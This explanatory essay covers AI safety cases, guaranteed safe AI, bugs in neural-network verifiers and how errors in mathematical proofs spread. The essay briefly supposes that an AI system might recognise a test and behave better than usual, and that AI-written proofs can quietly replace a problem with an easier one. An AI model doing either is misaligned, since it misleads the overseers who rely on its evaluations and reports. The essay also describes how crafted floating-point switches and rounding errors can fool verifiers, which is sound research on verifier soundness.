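The Nimrod's safety case relied mainly on engineers' judgements about hazards. Some AI researchers want the safety argument for a powerful AI system to include a mathematical proof, but AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute are developing safety cases that rely mostly on tests.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their approach adds three things to an AI system:

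- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Where a full proof is out of reach, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

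A proof that a chatbot's advice never injures anyone requires a world model, unlike a proof that the chatbot never prints a certain word, because injuries depend on what people do with the advice and how their bodies respond.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low, a model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one derived from the laws of physics ranks higher still. They also rank specifications, from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people might want. Engineers already write specifications for limited properties, such as a robot not hitting anything. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder.

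They doubt that tests alone can justify enough confidence. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. This is a good argument for theory, but less clearly for proofs, since bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

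Tegmark suggests having the AI system write a program, then verifying and deploying that program instead of the neural network. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he says that if Bengio invented a better way to steer a rocket, we would ask him for a program and verify it rather than send him up to steer. A program is usually easier to reason about than a network. AI systems can also help with the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. A comparable proof had taken its author several months by hand.

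### Safety cases for AI models

The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers have since published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

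Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at York, think these cases depend too much on tests of a finished model. Aerospace engineers test aircraft too, but they call one safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. One AI template links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument for why that evidence is enough. So a reader may not notice that the claim assumes, for example, that the testers got the model to show everything it can do.

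The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's life. A mathematical proof could be part of that evidence, but someone would still have to explain what it shows about the real system.

### A proof about a small network

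A neural network repeatedly adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the result. One common function, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a warehouse cart uses a tiny network to choose its speed. The inputs $x$ and $y$ are the distances in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead and to the side. The network's output, in metres per second, is

$$v=\max(0,\,x+y)+\max(0,\,x-y).$$

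The engineers want to prove that $v$ stays between 0 and 2 whenever $x$ and $y$ are both between 0 and 1. They can't test every pair of distances, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each part separately. Here $x+y$ is between 0 and 2, and $x-y$ is between $-1$ and 1. The first term of $v$ is therefore at most 2 and the second at most 1, so $v$ is between 0 and 3. This bound is correct but too loose, because the first term reaches its maximum only when $y=1$ and the second only when $y=0$.

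We can do better by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If $x\ge y$, then $v=(x+y)+(x-y)=2x$, which is at most 2.
- If $x<y$, the second term is zero and $v=x+y$, which is less than 2.

So $v$ is always between 0 and 2. In a large network, each ReLU can double the number of cases, so verifiers split only where simpler bounds are too loose.

This proves a fact about a formula. To conclude that the cart is safe, the engineers have to assume a good deal more.

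| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The verifier reasons correctly | It has a bug |
| The cart's computer calculates $v$ exactly | Rounding takes $v$ above 2 |
| The sensors measure the distances correctly | They miss a glass door |
| The cart moves at speed $v$ | The motor repeats an old command when a message is lost |
| World model: a collision at up to 2 metres per second is harmless | The engineers tested the bumper with a lighter load |
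| Specification: limiting the speed is enough | At $x=0$ and $y=1$ the network chooses 1 metre per second, so the cart keeps pushing someone it has pinned to a wall |

Software can check the first two assumptions if it has an exact description of how the cart's computer does arithmetic. People have to check the others by examining the cart, the warehouse and what they mean by "safe".

### When rounding invalidates a proof

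Rounding can break even this small proof. Suppose the cart's computer keeps only two significant digits and rounds halves up. If $x=1$ and $y=0.05$, it rounds $x+y=1.05$ to 1.1. It then adds $x-y=0.95$ to get 2.05 and rounds that to 2.1, which is over the limit.

Real computers keep many more digits, but they also do far more calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that classify small images. The verifier MIPVerify had reported these networks as robust for certain images, meaning that no change to the pixels within a small fixed limit would alter the classification.

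They first darkened each image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust. Next they used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. Finally they tried random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range, searching for one that made the real network give a wrong answer because of rounding errors. This worked in 82 of 320 attempts, across 64 images and five ways of running the same calculation. All five failed at least once, and one that uses a fast shortcut failed half the time.

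An ordinary image would rarely be so close to the limit, so these failures matter most if someone is trying to cause them. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness with a little room to spare is not a guaranteed remedy unless the margin provably covers the rounding errors, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify those errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how far a network can differ from the formula a verifier checks. Computers can get different answers by adding the same numbers in a different order. In a common number format, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds $2^{53}+1$ back to $2^{53}$, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1.

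They hid sums like these in a network that reads handwritten digits and used them as switches. With the switches in one position, the network got 98.11% of the digits right, and in the other it got 0.11%. One version failed when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, but worked when the same processor handled ten together.

All eight verifiers missed two of the switches. One depended on the precision of the numbers and made the network fail. The other depended on an unusual order of addition, which never occurred in the eight set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried. Nobody would build such a switch by accident, so, like the Lean kernel bugs, the switches matter most to people who receive work from someone they don't trust.

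The verifier would have to follow the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. More exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round. Matching the order is difficult on graphics processors, where it can change from run to run.

### Verifiers that prove false statements

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Researchers usually look for them by comparing verifiers. If one reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, the first must be wrong. But in a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set, and no other entrant could find a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unreliable.

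Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test for neural-network verifiers with known right answers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and right answers on nearby ones. They then discarded the planted errors that strong search methods could find, which left 206. A verifier that claims to prove there are no errors near one of these inputs must be wrong.

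Three of the four verifiers tested (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) reported proofs of false statements. On one network with nine planted errors, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false statements in at least one configuration.

Both verifiers had the same bug because both used a library called auto_LiRPA to calculate bounds. Some networks average neighbouring values in small windows. The library's code treated each window as starting where the previous one ends, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when that wasn't true. Because of this common-cause error, anyone who ran both verifiers as a double check could have got the same wrong answer twice. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

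Verifiers have improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with one incorrect result. Five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results, while NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false claims of safety. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor performance to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

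Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers made in two months using Claude Code, came second in the competition and had no incorrect results, but the judges could count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want every safety claim to eventually come with a proof that other software can check.

The competition also shows how narrow the existing proofs are. Its largest network has 138 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots, and many of the problems are about small changes to an image.

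### Bugs around verified software

Verifying programs instead of networks, as Tegmark suggests, avoids some of these difficulties and has a longer record. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and are meant to act as one reliable service.

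Researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement, and found none. Comparable systems without proofs have had many. But the researchers found 16 bugs elsewhere.

Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One system, Verdi, relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a request.

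Two bugs were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice. The program did discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, it still passed verification. With the same omission in a payment system's specification, a program that charges people twice could pass verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicate requests. The other bug was in a test for the system Chapar. The test checked a condition that the program had just established, so it could never fail.

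The last three were in the verification tools. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the verifier reported no errors and then, in a second message, that the prover had crashed. The build tool stopped reading after the first message, so it would then accept any program, even one that asserted something false.

The proofs therefore worked as intended, and the bugs were in what surrounded them. Much of the surrounding part was only a few hundred lines of code, so developers can test it thoroughly. But the study covered only three prototypes, and an AI system that acts in the world has many more connections to things outside the proof.

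### Can the world model and specification be right?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody can prove that the world model and the safety specification, its two most important parts, are correct. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from the model, but whether the model fits the world can only be checked by observation. A proof also cannot show that the specification captures what people mean by safety, because people have never written that down precisely.

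The proposal acknowledges much of the difficulty. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. "Harm" has no sharp boundary. We could instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Developers can specify something easier to define instead of harm, such as the cart's speed, but they can then miss a danger such as the cart crushing someone slowly.

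Accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety either, Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, because errors at any stage from observation to action can lead to unsafe decisions. A model of the warehouse could be right almost everywhere and wrong about glass doors. An AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may also choose the ones where the model is wrong.

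Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system is proved safe for $n$ steps, and the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. Then the system stays safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this is about 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only about 37% for a million. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate $\varepsilon$, which is as hard as estimating the chance that the collider argument was flawed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models whose errors they can measure. Such measurements would help most in situations similar to those in which the system collected its data.

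The model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier can check every possibility. For the cart, that could mean assuming that people might walk in any direction at any speed up to 3 metres per second. This is much safer than guessing, but if the list is too broad, the verifier may reject every cart that moves.

They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a dangerous plan has to work in only one way, while a safety proof has to cover every way that things could go wrong. People also may not be able to check a world model that an AI system finds useful.

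Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Because the proximity gaps conjecture had been openly stated as an assumption, designers could look up which of their systems were affected when researchers disproved it. But writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that it holds. Rogaway, for example, stated the conditions of his theorem and broke them in the same paper.

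The critics are right that these parts can't be proved, but the proofs can still be useful. The proof for the cart leaves a short list of assumptions that engineers can examine one at a time. A proof for an AI system that advises millions of people on any subject would leave an enormous number of assumptions, and most of the remaining risk would come from the possibility that one of them is false.

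### How one error could reach many safety cases

The bug in auto_LiRPA affected two verifiers. Safety cases could likewise share errors through templates, tests and AI-written proofs, although none of the studies above documents an AI safety case that failed this way.

The AI Security Institute's templates build on a framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues describe how one idea from that work has already spread. Clymer's paper suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report cited this recommendation, although Clymer's paper had discussed it only briefly. Safety engineers had originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had rejected them. The advice may still be good, since Ord and colleagues recommended something similar.

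A missing step in a template could spread in the same way. Suppose a template for arguing that a model can't do something dangerous covers only the model as released and leaves out what users could achieve by giving it better tools. Every company that filled in the template would leave this out too. Reviewers who used the template as a checklist would probably not notice.

Companies may also rely on the same tests, so one misleading test could undermine all their safety cases at once, however carefully each company did the rest of its work. For example, an AI system might recognise a test and behave better than usual, a possibility Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Several companies' models might all do this if they had learned about the same test from public descriptions.

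AI-written proofs add another risk. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warns that AI models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. As with the misstated theorems in Lean, a proof assistant can't detect this.

If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose a company asks for a program that never sends the same order twice, and the model takes this to mean never twice in a row. It could write a specification with that weaker requirement, then a program and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. Other companies that use the same model could get the same mistake in their software. A review by a second model would help only if that model didn't misread the request in the same way.

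The volume of AI output makes errors in specifications harder to catch. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a team at Microsoft used AI to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof in weeks. People still need to read the specifications, and AI can now write them faster than people can review them.

Fixing a shared error doesn't repair the safety cases that already relied on it. After the developers corrected auto_LiRPA, anyone who had used an older version to support a safety claim about an affected network needed to run the verification again. Developers of a free library usually don't know who these users are, just as nobody could list all the products that used OCB2.

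## How often proofs fail, how far errors travel, and what would have stopped them

How much to worry about shared errors like the one in auto_LiRPA depends on how often they occur. Nobody has measured this for safety cases, and there is little evidence even for published mathematics.

### How common errors are

The best-known estimate of how often proofs fail comes from Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Richard Hamming recalling that Boas thought most of the new results were true but the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Few people were better placed to judge, but this is an editor's impression, reported secondhand.

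In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Lamport (2022) counted errors using 84 reviews by George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who read papers more carefully than most reviewers did. Lamport judged that 28 of the papers had a serious error and that 11 of those had a false result. All the papers were in Bergman's field, and Lamport had to guess which mistakes were only misprints. Even if the papers had been a random sample, the true rate of serious errors could easily be anywhere from 24% to 44%.

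Lamport used to say in talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised and wrote that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

Published corrections are easier to count, and Joseph Grcar counted them in a 2013 study, *Errors and corrections in mathematics literature*. According to Lamport, Grcar wrote that authors report few errors this way, so his count is a lower limit.

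AI systems can now read far more papers than Bergman could. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes a system, built with the help of GPT-5 and Claude, that compared arXiv papers with its own proofs of the same results. The system reported errors in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% on numerical analysis and 6.1% on category theory.

These figures are hard to use because Rivin gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose that 5% of papers really have errors, and that the system finds 80% of those but also wrongly flags 6% of the sound papers (all invented figures). It would then flag

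$$0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.06\approx9.7\%$$

of all papers, close to the rate for numerical analysis, and more than half of the flags would be wrong.

There are other reasons for caution. The abstract gives the number of papers as over 37,000 and the conclusion as over 65,000, while the table adds up to about 49,000. An earlier version of Rivin's abstract reported no errors among 93 category theory papers. The system found errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four the verdict was that Euler and the system were both wrong. In one of these, the counterexample uses the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. Rivin describes the gaps between them as unbounded, although none is larger than 2.

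In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to look for mistakes in a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged five mistakes. He checked each one himself, and all five were real. One was in a paper of his own, where the theorem still seems to hold, but some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

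Another large search is Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, which appeared in early December 2026 and collects AI-written Lean versions of research papers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a count of 27,939 papers. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the records for 1,109 of them, about 4%, list a refuted key result. In these cases the AI couldn't prove a statement, looked for a counterexample instead, and had Lean check it.

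DeepMind warns against reading this as an error rate. The AI may have translated the statement wrongly or missed a convention that every reader in the field would know. According to DeepMind's records, AI agents reviewed the translations, and nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors.

Some of the flags seem to be real but minor. In one paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave a counterexample, a function that approaches 0 without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems.

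These estimates range from 4% to 50% partly because they count different things. Boas meant any wrong proof, Lamport counted serious errors, and DeepMind's figure covers only key statements that failed after translation. They all indicate that errors are common and that careful readers like Bergman find many more than journals correct.

### Why the famous errors are a biased sample

We know only about errors that somebody found. Mathematicians checked the four colour theorem and Grunwald's theorem closely because both mattered, but an error in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. Records of how long errors last are incomplete for the same reason, since they don't yet include a flawed proof from 2015 that someone may refute in 2040.

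False theorems are also easier to expose than flawed proofs of true ones, because anyone may come across a counterexample. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) explains that Euclid, in his first proposition, assumed without proof that two circles must cross if each passes through the other's centre. They do cross, so drawing them would not have revealed the gap. False theorems may therefore make up a larger share of famous errors than of all errors.

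But authors are probably more willing to announce an error when they already have a repair, as happened with MIP\* = RE. If so, the known cases turned out better than errors usually do.

A collection that someone has checked in full avoids some of these biases. When German publishers planned an edition of David Hilbert's papers, they found many errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. Gian-Carlo Rota, quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, says she could fix every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for a claimed proof of the continuum hypothesis. This agrees with Boas's view that most results are true, though Hilbert was not a typical author.

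### When a theorem depends on 100 others

Suppose a theorem depends on 100 earlier results, and each has a 1% chance of a flawed proof, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 proofs are sound is

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37.$$

If only one flaw in twenty makes the statement itself false, each statement has a 0.05% chance of being false. The chance that all 100 statements are true is then

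$$0.9995^{100}\approx0.95.$$

The higher figure applies when an author uses the results without relying on how they were proved, because then only the statements need to be true. An author who adapts the proofs may also need them to be sound.

The answer depends heavily on the one-in-twenty figure, which is only an assumption. In Lamport's sample, 11 of the 28 papers with errors had a false result. If we use that proportion instead, the chance that all 100 statements are true falls from 0.95 to 0.67. If each of the 100 results had a 13% chance of being false, as in the papers Bergman reviewed, the chance that all were true would be about one in a million.

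Mathematics would hardly work if that were true. The most widely used results are probably much more reliable than the average paper, because people have taught, reproved and applied them. Many false statements also become true with one more condition, which may already hold where they are used. And a false statement among the 100 doesn't necessarily make the final theorem false, since people often need only part of what it claims.

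The calculation also assumes 100 different results. If the 100 citations lead back to only 20 results, the chance that all the proofs are sound rises to $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82.

Now suppose that 100 results all use the same lemma, which has a 1% chance of being wrong and is the only possible source of error. On average one result in the 100 is affected, just as when the flaws are independent. But 99 times out of 100 nothing is wrong, and the other time all 100 results lose their proofs at once, so for the field as a whole failure is rarer but much worse. Someone who needs all 100 results is better off, because the chance that they are all sound is 0.99, compared with 0.37 when the flaws are independent.

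With checks the situation is reversed, because one check that catches an error is enough to stop it. But as with the legs of a safety argument, adding more checks can't make up for a false assumption they all share.

### How belief can outrun the evidence

If each step of a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof with 700 steps has about an even chance of containing an error. Yet mathematicians are almost certain of theorems with much longer proofs. Viteri and DeDeo use a mathematical model to explain how this certainty could arise in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020).

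In one model of how readers come to believe a proof, the proof is a network of claims, each linked to the claims it depends on. A simulated reader either believes or doubts each claim and keeps reconsidering them one at a time. He is more likely to believe a claim if he believes the claims linked to it. Support runs in both directions, so a theorem that seems obviously true supports the axioms it rests on, as well as being supported by them. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time he believes it.

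The strength of a link, $\beta$, corresponds to an error rate per step of

$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the error rate is one half, so a link tells the reader nothing. At $\beta=2.3$ it is about 1%.

In a simple chain of claims, doubt accumulates with every step. In a network, there can be many routes between two claims. If each step has a 1% chance of error, an argument of 20 steps in a row fails about 18% of the time. If the same 20 steps form two separate ten-step arguments for one conclusion, the chance that both fail is less than 1%.

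Longer routes carry less support, but a network can have exponentially more of them. Once the links are strong enough, the number of routes makes up for the weakness of each, and belief jumps to near certainty across the network. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, after sudden physical changes such as water freezing. In their networks it happens at an error rate of roughly 10% per step.

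They tested the model on 48 proofs written in the proof assistant Coq and on four human texts, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With a 1% error rate per step, belief in the final theorem was above 99% for most of the Coq proofs, so the reader was surer of the theorem than of any single step. For Wiles's proof, belief was 94%, partly because he didn't mention every standard fact each time he used it, which left fewer links.

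Doubt can spread through a network of claims as easily as belief. It spreads less if the proof consists of modules, which are groups of claims with many links inside the group and few outside. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that a paper of over 100 pages in his field typically has five or six almost separate parts, and that his group checks some parts in Lean so that they can take more risks with the rest.

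A reader who is surer of the conclusion can be less sure overall. If support runs only from the theorem down to the axioms, the axioms can no longer support anything, and most of the ways one claim could support another disappear.

The model describes how people come to believe a theorem, whether or not it is true. Viteri and DeDeo warn that mathematicians could come to believe an erroneous theorem "incorrectly but explosively" if its consequences are reasonable. Something like this probably happened with Grunwald's theorem, which had two published proofs and many true consequences. Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones, so we don't know whether fatal errors leave recognisable traces in a network. They also didn't measure what any real reader believed.

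Whatever the model of belief, most claims in the networks rely on only a few others, while a small number support hundreds of times more claims than average. Claims used ten times as often are roughly 100 times rarer. If links between papers follow the same pattern, a few lemmas account for much of the risk, and checking those first would make the best use of checkers' time.

### Errors that later authors inherited

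Eight of the first 51 papers Bergman reviewed had false results. Two of the eight were wrong because they used results from two other papers in the same sample.

In the case that Brent investigated, Léo Agélas borrowed Mladen Vassilev-Missana's argument for a false identity, wrote out the details and extended it to a wider family of functions, rather than just citing the result. He carried the error over, even though adapting a proof is supposed to test it. Natarajan and Vidick did the same with the low-degree theorem.

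Brent found a way to refute the identity without a computer, by writing both sides as sums of terms $a_n/n^s$ and comparing the coefficients at $n=30$. The left side, $2/\zeta(s)$, has the coefficient $-2$. The right side is built from $P(s)$, $P(s)^2$ and $P(2s)$, where $P(s)$ is a sum over the primes. Multiplying two such sums never produces a number with three different prime factors, so the coefficient at $30=2\times3\times5$ is zero. This short check would have protected both authors, but each would have had to doubt the identity first.

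### The cases compared

The years in this table run from when experts began to rely on an argument to when somebody found the error.

| Argument | Years | Is the statement true? | What depended on it | How the error came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's four colour proof, 1879 | 11 | Yes | A few results on colouring | Heawood drew a map that defeats the method | Correct proof in 1976 |
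| Completeness theorem, 1904 | 17 | Only in part | Much of the Italian theory of surfaces | Severi found a flaw in his own proof | Another proof supported the main use |
| Grunwald's theorem, 1933 | 15 | No | The theorem on division algebras, among others | Wang studied the second proof after a seminar | Corrected with one condition |
| Severi's finiteness assumption, 1934 | 34 | No | An unknown number of results | Mumford disproved it with Severi's own method | Several conclusions were false |
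| Quasithin groups, about 1980 | At least 10 | Yes | Everything that used the classification | Readers saw that the manuscript was incomplete | New proof in 2004 |
| Unbalanced Group Theorem, 1986 | 40 | Yes | Everything that used the classification | Axiom formalised the proof | Replacement argument |
| Strict groupoids, 1991 | 7 | No | Little, because others avoided it | Simpson proved that it fails for the sphere | Voevodsky accepted this in 2013 |
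| Presheaf lemma, 1993 | 6 | No | Foundations of motivic cohomology | Voevodsky lectured on it | A weaker lemma was enough |
| RSA-OAEP, 1994 | 7 | For RSA only | An encryption standard | Shoup examined the proof | New proof for RSA |
| Collider survival argument, 1999 | 6 | Probably | A safety review | Tegmark and Bostrom questioned the evidence | Repaired |
| OCB2, 2004 | 14 | No | An international standard and unknown products | Two researchers reread the proof | Removed from the standard |
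| Nimrod safety case, 2005 | 1 | No | Every flight | An aircraft caught fire | 14 deaths |
| Low-degree theorem, 2013 | 7 | Unknown | Four later papers | The authors who had used it announced the gap | Main results restored, some lost |
| Weil classes, 2026 | 1 day | Unknown | Two papers | OpenAI withdrew it | Three papers withdrawn |

In most of the mathematical cases, somebody found the error by going through the proof again to teach it, improve it or formalise it. The main exceptions are Mumford and Simpson, who each proved something that contradicted the accepted statement. Heavy use gave little protection. The classification has more dependent results than anything else in the table, yet the error in one part of it, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, lasted longest.

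Most of the important dependent results survived because they required less than the full claim. OCB2's users, however, needed its theorem to hold against every possible attack, because a single exception is enough for an attacker.

### An assumption that had a name

Complexity theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis almost as if it were a theorem, though it was never proved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero.

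On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced refutation of the hypothesis. It gives a method that is faster than $2^{cn}$ for every such $c$ once $n$ is large enough. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published its own refutation. Refuting the hypothesis also disproves a stronger version of it, on which many other results relied.

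Each dependent result is a theorem that if the hypothesis holds, some other problem takes at least a certain amount of time. To prove one, a researcher shows how to turn a fast method for the other problem into a fast method for 3-SAT. Those conversions still work, so nobody has to withdraw the theorems. But the theorems no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard, though some of them may be.

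Authors had named the hypothesis in their theorem statements, so anyone can find most of the affected results by searching for its name. Severi's readers had no such name to search for. Because the hypothesis was named, careful readers also already knew that the results were conditional.

But the label didn't reduce the damage. A single refutation removed the support for a large body of work in one day, as expected when many results share one assumption. A label also can't help someone who gave up looking for a faster method after reading in a textbook that the problem was hard, with no explanation of why.

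### Machine checking

A proof assistant would have stopped most of the mathematical errors in the table, because each author would have had to prove the step that failed. Kempe, for example, would have had to show that his two swaps never interfere. A proof assistant could not have helped with Severi's assumption until somebody defined his terms precisely, and it would not have revealed that the Nimrod's hot pipes were badly insulated.

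Until recently the main objection to formalising proofs was how much work it took. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that people or AI systems have formalised, and almost all are famous, such as the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. But AI has greatly reduced the work needed to formalise ordinary papers. Taylor, who had been a weak student in a Lean course in 2025, formalised two joint papers with a colleague within a month in early 2026. By November more than a dozen people in his field had formalised papers of their own.

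Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor's *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* gives prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Lean's main library. The prompts would easily cover Kempe's proof, but not OpenAI's withdrawn paper on Weil classes, which needs definitions the library lacks.

### Reading the statements

Somebody who knows the subject still has to compare each formal statement with the theorem it is meant to express. This check would catch the paper whose Lean code proves a corollary instead of Lech's conjecture, and the specification that lets a payment system charge people twice. It would not have caught Kempe's error or Grunwald's, because both men stated exactly what they meant. Even a careful reading of Grunwald's theorem would not reveal that it is false.

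The work needed to check a statement varies enormously. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check the statements in his own papers with confidence. In July 2026 an AI system answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's by finding a counterexample. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that checking the 1,076-line Lean file took less than five minutes, because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups has about 5,600 lines of definitions to read, and few people are qualified to judge all of them.

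Readers can miss an error in a definition even in an ordinary paper. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a counterexample to a lemma in a joint paper. The theorem was safe because it didn't need the lemma. But the authors had also misdescribed a key definition used in every later statement, and neither the referee nor the person who sent the counterexample had noticed.

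Software can point readers to doubtful passages. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one possible meaning. This works less well for OpenAI's manuscripts, because most have no human author who could say what a statement was supposed to mean. According to 新智元, a team at ETH Zurich built HumanLean to find differences between OpenAI's papers and their Lean code.

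### Records of what depends on what

A record of dependencies can show who is affected by an error, though it can't prevent one. It would have helped most with Severi's assumption and with the products that used OCB2. It could also have revealed that a main case of the classification relied on an unpublished manuscript, years before most users learned of it.

DeepMind's collection already has a system of this kind. When a proof needs a known theorem that nobody has yet formalised, the AI adds the theorem as an axiom, called a megatheorem, and records it in the paper's data. If a megatheorem turned out to be false, anyone could list the papers in the collection that assume it.

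A later proof can also remove such an assumption. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalised a counterexample to one of Paul Erdős's conjectures, but its Lean proof assumed a deep theorem of number theory. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had steered an AI model to a complete version, 1.2 million lines long, that did not assume the theorem.

For ordinary papers, the harder part is telling people about an error. In December 1889 Henri Poincaré admitted a fatal error in a prize-winning paper on the motion of the planets, after an editor, Edvard Phragmén, asked him about parts he found hard to follow. The journal had just begun sending out printed copies. Its founder, Gösta Mittag-Leffler, got nearly all of them back, and printing the corrected version cost more than Poincaré's prize.

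Once a paper is online, nobody can take it back, so Castillo-Ramirez proposes linking each paper to a public record of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Software could then notify everyone whose work cites that paper. With such a notice, people using Voevodsky's lemma would have learned of the error in 2000, six years before the correction appeared in print.

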